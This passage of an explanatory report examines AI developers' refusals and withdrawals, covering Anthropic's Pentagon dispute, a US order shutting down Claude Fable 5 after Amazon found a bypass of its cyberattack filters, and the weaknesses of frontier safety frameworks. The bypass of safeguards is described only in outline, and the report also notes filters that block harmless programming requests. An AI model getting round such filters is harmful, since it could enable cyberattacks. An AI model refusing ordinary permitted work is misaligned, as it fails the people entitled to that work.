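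Michael has since described the limits as broader than the two in the court record. In a television interview in November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that description and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She cited Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

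The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. They thought those intentions irrelevant because the law covers a supplier's actions regardless of motive.

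This reading could affect every developer that sells to the American military, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign suppliers into one that could apply to any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

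For now the department can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. These restrictions are much narrower than those Hegseth announced in February. Lin struck down the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and ETV Bharat notes that the September ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the federal government.

### What the refusal cost and what it changed

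Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned from the $200 million agreement.

The designation did some damage before a court could intervene. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin suspended most of the measures within a month, and in November the company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence contracts, might not have survived the first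 month. Anthropic's recovery also depended on a judge who ruled quickly, so it offers little evidence of what would happen to a developer that refused in a country with weaker courts.

The Pentagon had a substitute within hours of the break with Anthropic, when OpenAI announced a deal. It had already arranged to use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". He was criticising a direct competitor, and the memo isn't enough to establish whether OpenAI's safeguards would restrain the military more or less than Anthropic's limits had.

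The military took longer to replace Claude where it already relied on it. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. The department did not say until September that it had stopped using them, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Google had left the Maven programme in 2019, and the programme later came to depend on Anthropic's model, which it then had to replace as well.

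It is unknown whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. If the Pentagon never meant to use Claude for those purposes, the refusal prevented nothing in the short run. If the Pentagon did mean to, rivals could probably supply much of what it needed, although there is no public evidence of how well their models would do the work. The refusal did bring the question of these uses before the courts and the public, which a quiet agreement would not have done.

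### Ending a contract, disabling services and refusing terms

| | Google, 2018 | Microsoft, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the contract | $9 million according to Google, more according to its emails | Unknown for the unit; $133 million over three years for the ministry | Up to $200 million over two years |
| Main warning | Staff protest after a press report | Press reports and staff protest | The customer's demand for new terms |
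| Time from warning to decision | 12 weeks | 7 weeks from the August report, about 8 months from the first | About 5 months from the demand, 2 days from the ultimatum |
| Form of exit | Let the contract expire | Disabled some services for one unit | Refused new terms, and the customer left |
| How long the customer kept the service | 9 months after the decision | No time after the decision | About 7 months after the refusal |
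| Replacement | Palantir, Anduril and others | Reportedly Amazon, unconfirmed | OpenAI, Google and xAI |

Letting a contract expire is the easiest way to leave. The developer breaks no promise and the customer has time to prepare, so the customer has little to sue over and little excuse to retaliate. But the disputed use continues until the contract ends, and Google was still supplying Maven nine months after deciding not to renew. Continuing to supply the customer is hard to defend if the developer believes that people are being wrongly killed or spied on in the meantime.

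Disabling particular services stops the use much faster, without disrupting legitimate work. Microsoft could do it because it ran the servers, could identify the customer's subscriptions and already had a rule against mass surveillance. Anthropic had such a rule too but didn't control the machines, so it couldn't do the same. A developer that delivers a model to run on a customer's classified network gives up the power to enforce its own terms, and it should decide beforehand whether it can accept that.

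Anthropic had the advantage of acting before any known misuse, whereas Microsoft acted after the recordings had been accumulating for three years. Anthropic kept supplying the uses it accepted and left the customer to choose between those and nothing. But a developer that refuses in advance has to argue about a harm that hasn't happened, against a customer that denies planning it, and it leaves the final decision to the customer. Anthropic learned its departure date from a social media post, whereas Google's managers could choose when to leave.

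In each dispute, the customer already had other suppliers or found them, and none of the developers' decisions demonstrably ended the disputed use. All three companies were very large and the contracts were a small part of their business, so these cases are a poor guide to what a developer would do if one military customer provided most of its revenue.

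## A frontier model switched off by government order

Less than four months after Anthropic lost one customer in its dispute with the Pentagon, another part of the US government made it cut off every user of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wanted to keep both models running, whereas OpenAI had chosen to remove GPT-4o.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released the two models, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five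 other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Both could be largely true, since Anthropic may have refused because it had seen so little evidence.

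A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

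Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. An American company that uses the model through the API may employ foreigners or serve foreign customers, and Anthropic can't see who is behind each request. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restrictions of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

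On 26 June, Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to check each user's nationality. Anthropic couldn't have arranged this alone on 12 June, because it needed the government's permission. It could have kept some American users online if it had already verified their citizenship, but few people would welcome proving their nationality to use a chatbot.

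### The security concern and Anthropic's objection

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks said the bypass gave people access to something that worked as a cyber weapon. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might happen within weeks. The news site Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

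These reasons imply different conditions for lifting the order. A repair would be enough if the bypass was the problem, but Anthropic could only wait if government systems weren't ready. In a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick which criteria he would use and who would decide. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

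Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other models could also find. It later tested eight other models, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. They included Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The company also argued that getting past a filter isn't necessarily dangerous. It had set Fable's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A bypass may unlock only those requests, a particular harmful ability, or a whole class of harmful abilities. Anthropic placed every bypass reported by 30 June in the mildest of these three categories.

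The government's position was stronger than this account suggests. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable is the same model with filters added, so its safety depends on them more than a weaker model's would. An official who hears on a Thursday night that someone has got past the filters can't know how much further an attacker could go. Anthropic's tests showed that the reported results were commonplace. That is good evidence that the report didn't justify a shutdown, but the tests couldn't rule out a worse bypass that nobody had reported.

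Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though their signatures are not a test of the model. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, their agreement is some of the best evidence on Anthropic's side, although the public learned of it from Anthropic.

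It is also unclear what the government had agreed to before the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to the company had earlier claimed only that officials were told and didn't object. A developer that wants to rely on a regulator's approval should get it in writing, including what the regulator would do if someone later found a weakness.

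### What happened to customers

Fable's customers lost a model they had used for three days. On 12 June, GitHub suspended it across Copilot, its programming assistant, but kept Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (GitHub, 2026). GitHub had been introducing Fable gradually, and business customers' administrators had to switch it on, so many customers had probably not yet built anything that depended on it.

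At GitLab, another programming platform, everyone who chose Fable in the chat tool got an error message. GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026), shows that users had to select another model by hand and that engineers stopped the errors by removing Fable from the company's services. A company that depends on an outside model could avoid this by setting up an automatic switch to a second model that it has already tested on the same work.

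Some users had more to lose. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer networks. European politicians from several parties took the shutdown as a warning about relying on technology that a foreign government can switch off. A rival model from another American company would give only partial protection, because the same government could restrict it too.

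There is little evidence about compensation. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions also warned business customers that standard service agreements usually don't cover a suspension ordered by a government. If this is right, customers bore much of the exit cost, although they had no part in the decision.

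### The terms of the return

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft restored it on their cloud platforms soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Fable came back with an extra filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and some users soon complained that the model had got worse. If weaker models could already do what the filter blocks, as Anthropic maintains, the filter prevents little harm and mainly served to get the model restored.

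Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases" but didn't elaborate. Anthropic describes the promises as voluntary and partly a continuation of existing work, so it's hard to tell which of them the government required.

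When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic at first let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would pay for it separately. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* points out that this was less than the company had offered at launch. Anthropic later extended the period, and its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) gives 19 July as the final date for some plans. Anthropic offered subscribers credits to soften the change in terms, not to compensate them for the shutdown.

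### What can be learned from the shutdown

Anthropic switched off Fable in under five hours, so a developer that runs its model on its own and its partners' servers can't plausibly claim that it would need weeks to shut it down. But customers had had little time to depend on Fable, and other Claude models were still running.

The case is not evidence that Anthropic would quickly withdraw a product on its own initiative. The company had argued against the withdrawal all day, and it complied because the law required it.

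Whether the order was right depends on what officials could reasonably have believed on 12 June. Fable's safe return doesn't prove that they were wrong to suspend it, because a short suspension while experts examine a possible danger is often sensible, as the chemical plant example showed. The absence of a known attack also doesn't show that the order prevented one. The government might have achieved much the same by sending every cybersecurity request to an older model for two weeks. That would have let most users keep using Fable, but it would have relied on the filters that officials had just stopped trusting.

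### Whether the order discourages disclosure

Some critics think the order will make developers hide weaknesses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage developers from being open with the government. Scenarica, a commentator, predicts in *The Kill Switch* that developers will reduce voluntary safety disclosures to avoid attracting regulators, but offers no data to support this.

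Developers have an incentive to hide weaknesses that could lead to a shutdown order, but its strength depends partly on how likely outsiders are to find them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a 30% chance of receiving an order if it reports a weakness. If it keeps quiet, there's a 40% chance that an outsider finds and reports the weakness. If one does, there's a 60% chance of an order. Keeping quiet then carries a 24% risk of an order, so a developer that cares only about avoiding one will say nothing. If outsiders would find the weakness 80% of the time, the risk of keeping quiet doubles to 48% and reporting becomes safer. Reporting is also safer if the government gives developers who come forward time to make repairs and so cuts their 30% risk to 10%.

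Anthropic wasn't punished for reporting this weakness, because Amazon reported it. This suggests to other developers that silence may not protect them. But Anthropic had said at the launch that no model could resist every bypass, and an official later held much the same thing against the company, telling Axios that it had known a bypass could happen and released the model anyway. Developers could conclude that admitting a general limitation is risky even when everyone in the industry shares it.

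The order may also affect how people report weaknesses. A researcher who wants a fault repaired may hesitate to report it if doing so could cause a worldwide shutdown, while a competitor might be tempted to exaggerate a fault. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American model whenever a vulnerability comes to light, no matter who reports it.

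So far, developers have visibly moved towards more disclosure. Anthropic promised to report serious bypasses to the government and set up a programme for outside researchers to submit them. OpenAI showed its next models to officials before release. But both companies were under pressure, and these steps do not show what developers look for or write down in private. A company can search less thoroughly, and so have less to report, without breaking a promise to report what it finds.

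Predictable rules would weaken the incentive to hide problems. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. Companies that sell these models are not neutral judges of severity, so the scale will be more useful if governments help set it.

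### The American legal power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately require one company to get a licence, without public consultation. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

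It is uncertain whether the law reaches this far. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can use enough of a model's answers to train a copy of it, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds that argument weak, because the rules don't treat finished software as a release even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't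 cover it.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it. Suing would probably have taken Anthropic longer than negotiating. This delay is a weakness of relying on courts to correct a mistaken suspension, since a product can lose its customers before a judge rules.

Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Days before the order, Amodei had proposed such a power, which would rely on third-party assessments and include safeguards against political favouritism.

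### The power in the EU AI Act

European Union law includes such a power. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The Commission can also request that the provider meet its legal duties or reduce a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole.

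The Act uses some of these words more narrowly than people usually do. For AI systems, it defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. The two are nearly the same in practice for a model on the provider's own servers, because cutting off access does both. If the weights have been published, only withdrawal is possible.

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test the model. It may also open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers remedies, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking the model off the market. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety enforcement. The table compares these procedures with the June order.

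| | US order, June 2026 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals anywhere, and in practice everyone | Users in the EU |
| Reasons given to the developer | The legal grounds, without the supporting facts | The exact grounds for the measure |
| Hearing beforehand | Phone calls on the day | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the case is urgent |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
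| Ways to end the measure | A licence, a new decision by the department, or a lawsuit | Agreed remedies, a new decision by the Commission, or a challenge in the EU courts |

The exception for urgent cases matters most here because, if Amazon had taken its report to Brussels, the Commission could have argued that ten working days was too long to leave the model running. It would still have had to state its reasons, hear Anthropic as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision. The Act sets no precise threshold for withdrawal. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 lets it request a model's withdrawal wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". The Act therefore protects a provider better against a secret or unexplained order than against a mistaken judgement of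 the risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It has apparently not yet used them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although it could hold a structured dialogue without the public knowing. An EU order should be easier to confine to the people it is meant for, because a provider can usually tell which country a customer is in, even when it can't tell their nationality.

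## Written commitments: what developers promised and what happened

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards or a halt. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Nine companies have conditions for halting plans to deploy a model and eight have conditions for halting development, but withdrawing a model that people already use isn't among the nine common elements that METR compares.

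The frameworks also concentrate on extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so it did not apply to GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic's two limits on military use came from its usage rules, which are separate from its framework. Even the Fable 5 shutdown, which concerned cyberattacks, fits the frameworks poorly. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect a week after Fable's return has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

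### Rules for models already in use

For each of five companies, the table gives the rules that come closest to covering a deployed model. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on METR and on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Company | Condition | What the company would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | None specific to a model in use, but a report every three to six months covers all public models | Explain whether the benefits justify the risks |
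| OpenAI (April 2025) | Reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected | Check the evidence and review the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | A model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse | Respond with safeguards that "may include" certain listed measures |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop development |
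| xAI | Risks are "material and unjustifiable" | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

Of these rules, only xAI's clearly covers switching off a running system, but the word "may" leaves the company free to do nothing, and the rule describes a suspension rather than a withdrawal. Meta's promise to stop is firmer but applies to development.

OpenAI sets no deadline for its review. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what to do and can also recommend changes to the framework. Senior management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group aims to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible when a narrow restriction would be enough but favors continued deployment even when it wouldn't be.

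At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule without a waiting period.

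Between its regular reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. It doesn't have to publish one if it discovers that a public model is more dangerous than tests had shown. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing a deployment in cases the policy doesn't cover, so it might act at once, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

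It is harder to tell who would decide at other developers. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that a company doesn't mention the subject, 50% that it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all 780 scores.

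The median overall score was 18%. This is partly because the standard is demanding, since older industries took decades to develop these practices. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could do much better without developing new practices.

One criterion asks whether a company has a clear policy to halt if it can't achieve the safeguards it requires.

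| Company | Overall score | Score on halting | Main weakness in the promise to halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (May 2025 version) | 34% | 50% | Removing a deployed model is a last resort, and the wording on deployment is weaker than on training |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | Doesn't cover removing a deployed model |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | Covers only dangers that its model would uniquely enable |
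| xAI | 16% | 50% | Heavily hedged |
| The other eight, including Google DeepMind | 8% to 24% | 25% or less | Mostly no clear, binding promise |

Other gaps would affect a decision to withdraw. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on watching for new kinds of risk after release, so a company might not learn that its product had become dangerous. None set a maximum acceptable risk that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI, for example, defines the severity of the harm it wants to prevent but not how likely that harm can become before it acts.

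The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a brief framework. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to be useful. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third overall, write its framework.

### Anthropic's rule for an underestimated model

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, covered deployed models that turned out to be more capable than their tests had shown. If a model could pass the tests for a higher danger level, Anthropic would stop supplying new customers and check whether any existing use posed a serious enough risk to count as an emergency. In an emergency, it would work rapidly to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, but the policy set no deadline for any of this.

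Only existing customers have arranged their work around the model, so treating them differently from new customers makes sense if the concern is dependence. It makes less sense if the concern is misuse, because an attacker may already have an account.

Anthropic expected that in most cases it wouldn't need to remove the model, because it had built in a safety buffer. It measured scale as computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It aimed to set its tests to give a warning at a sixth of the scale at which a model would become dangerous, and to test again each time the scale had grown fourfold. A model just below the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and reach only two-thirds of the dangerous scale.

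Anthropic couldn't measure the buffer with confidence. It reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and still publishes the results in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company admitted that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. Some tests had also left out basic ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Leaving these out makes a tester more likely to underestimate a model, which is the situation the 2023 rule was written for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. But it had expected to remove models only rarely because it was counting on a buffer that it couldn't reliably predict.

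The new policy that month replaced the fixed sixfold buffer with more general requirements. By May 2025, the policy mentioned removing a deployed model only as a last resort, and the July 2026 version has no rule for an underestimated model.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic explained that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't arisen yet but was likely enough to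 prepare for.

The company now promises to delay only a model that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that signals a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and only under certain competitive conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks, it will delay until it can match their precautions.

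Anthropic has not promised to delay in what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that a clear lead would be rare. A model that could help people make biological weapons but couldn't automate research wouldn't trigger a delay under either promise, although Anthropic says it will maintain its existing safeguards against that danger.

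The racing model supports part of Anthropic's reasoning, but a company that withdraws one product usually stays in the race and can keep studying safety. Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is therefore a weak argument against having a withdrawal rule.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the new policy by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and points out that Anthropic's new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

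Anthropic still paused after dropping the pledge. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it delayed the early training of new models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. A company can evidently pause without a written duty to, though pausing training is easier than withdrawing a product.

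### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model with more than a "medium risk". Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

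This is the replacement argument turned into a written rule, and the condition about overall risk is harder to meet than it looks, because OpenAI could stay stricter than its rival and still add a great deal of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and a rival's stop 50%. Out of 1,000 attackers, 50 succeed with OpenAI's model. If the other 950 all turn to the rival, 475 of them succeed there, for a total of 525. Now suppose OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 51%. Then 490 attackers succeed with its model and 255 with the rival's, for a total of 745, an increase of 42%. Relaxing would make no difference only if the rival stopped nobody and every blocked attacker switched.

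Two companies with this clause couldn't lead each other to lower their standards, because each would have to stay stricter than the other. But both could still lower their standards towards those of a third company without the clause. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already created the danger and Anthropic would add little to it. The 2026 policy still allows this argument but now requires Anthropic to compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant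 effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no harder to adopt, though not necessarily to delay a release to do so.

Meta's threshold covers only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Once another company's model can enable the same catastrophe, Meta may no longer have to stop, even if it hasn't relaxed any safeguard. Anthropic's main technical defence of Fable 5 was that eight other models could reproduce the most serious reported result. Under a rule like Meta's, a danger shared by that many models wouldn't meet the threshold.

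Under these clauses, a developer whose safeguards were failing could keep its product running by arguing that a rival's careless release had already created the same danger.

### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

The 2025 framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI did not promise to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but wrote that it expected to. On 18 August 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the 2025 framework, so OpenAI seems not to have updated the framework before its first model reached Critical.

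The framework also required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI paused some training and research in August, before it formally classified Astra as Critical, and then announced the classification and the stronger safeguards together. If the safeguards were ready by then, the rule never formally required a halt. A company that decides both when a model becomes Critical and when its safeguards are good enough can make the two dates coincide.

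OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes stricter practices. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These changes mainly make the decision to release a model more rigorous, much as OpenAI's changes after the GPT-4o rollback did.

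OpenAI has also begun arguing for a different response to careless rivals. InfoCom reported in December that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common safety standards so that companies taking more precautions wouldn't be at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. Common standards would reduce the need for a clause that lets a company relax whenever a rival does, but the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

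### What could make a promise binding

Publishing a promise puts a company's reputation at stake and lets outsiders notice if the company weakens the promise. It can also create legal risk. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October accused it mainly of making unfounded claims about safety, so a company's lawyers have reason to prefer vague wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by Zach Stein-Perlman, criticizes the 2025 text for generally not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

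A board can stop managers from ignoring a rule if it hears about the problem. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. But a board that can enforce a policy can usually rewrite it too. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes, but the policy doesn't require the trust's consent. In the experiments on failing products, rules that executives set for themselves did little, and a policy that a company can amend at will has much the same weakness.

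A published framework isn't normally a contract, so a member of the public would struggle to enforce it. Contracts with customers can help or hinder a withdrawal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which could prevent the company from guaranteeing a service it might later need to switch off.

Law can bind a company more firmly than a voluntary promise. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

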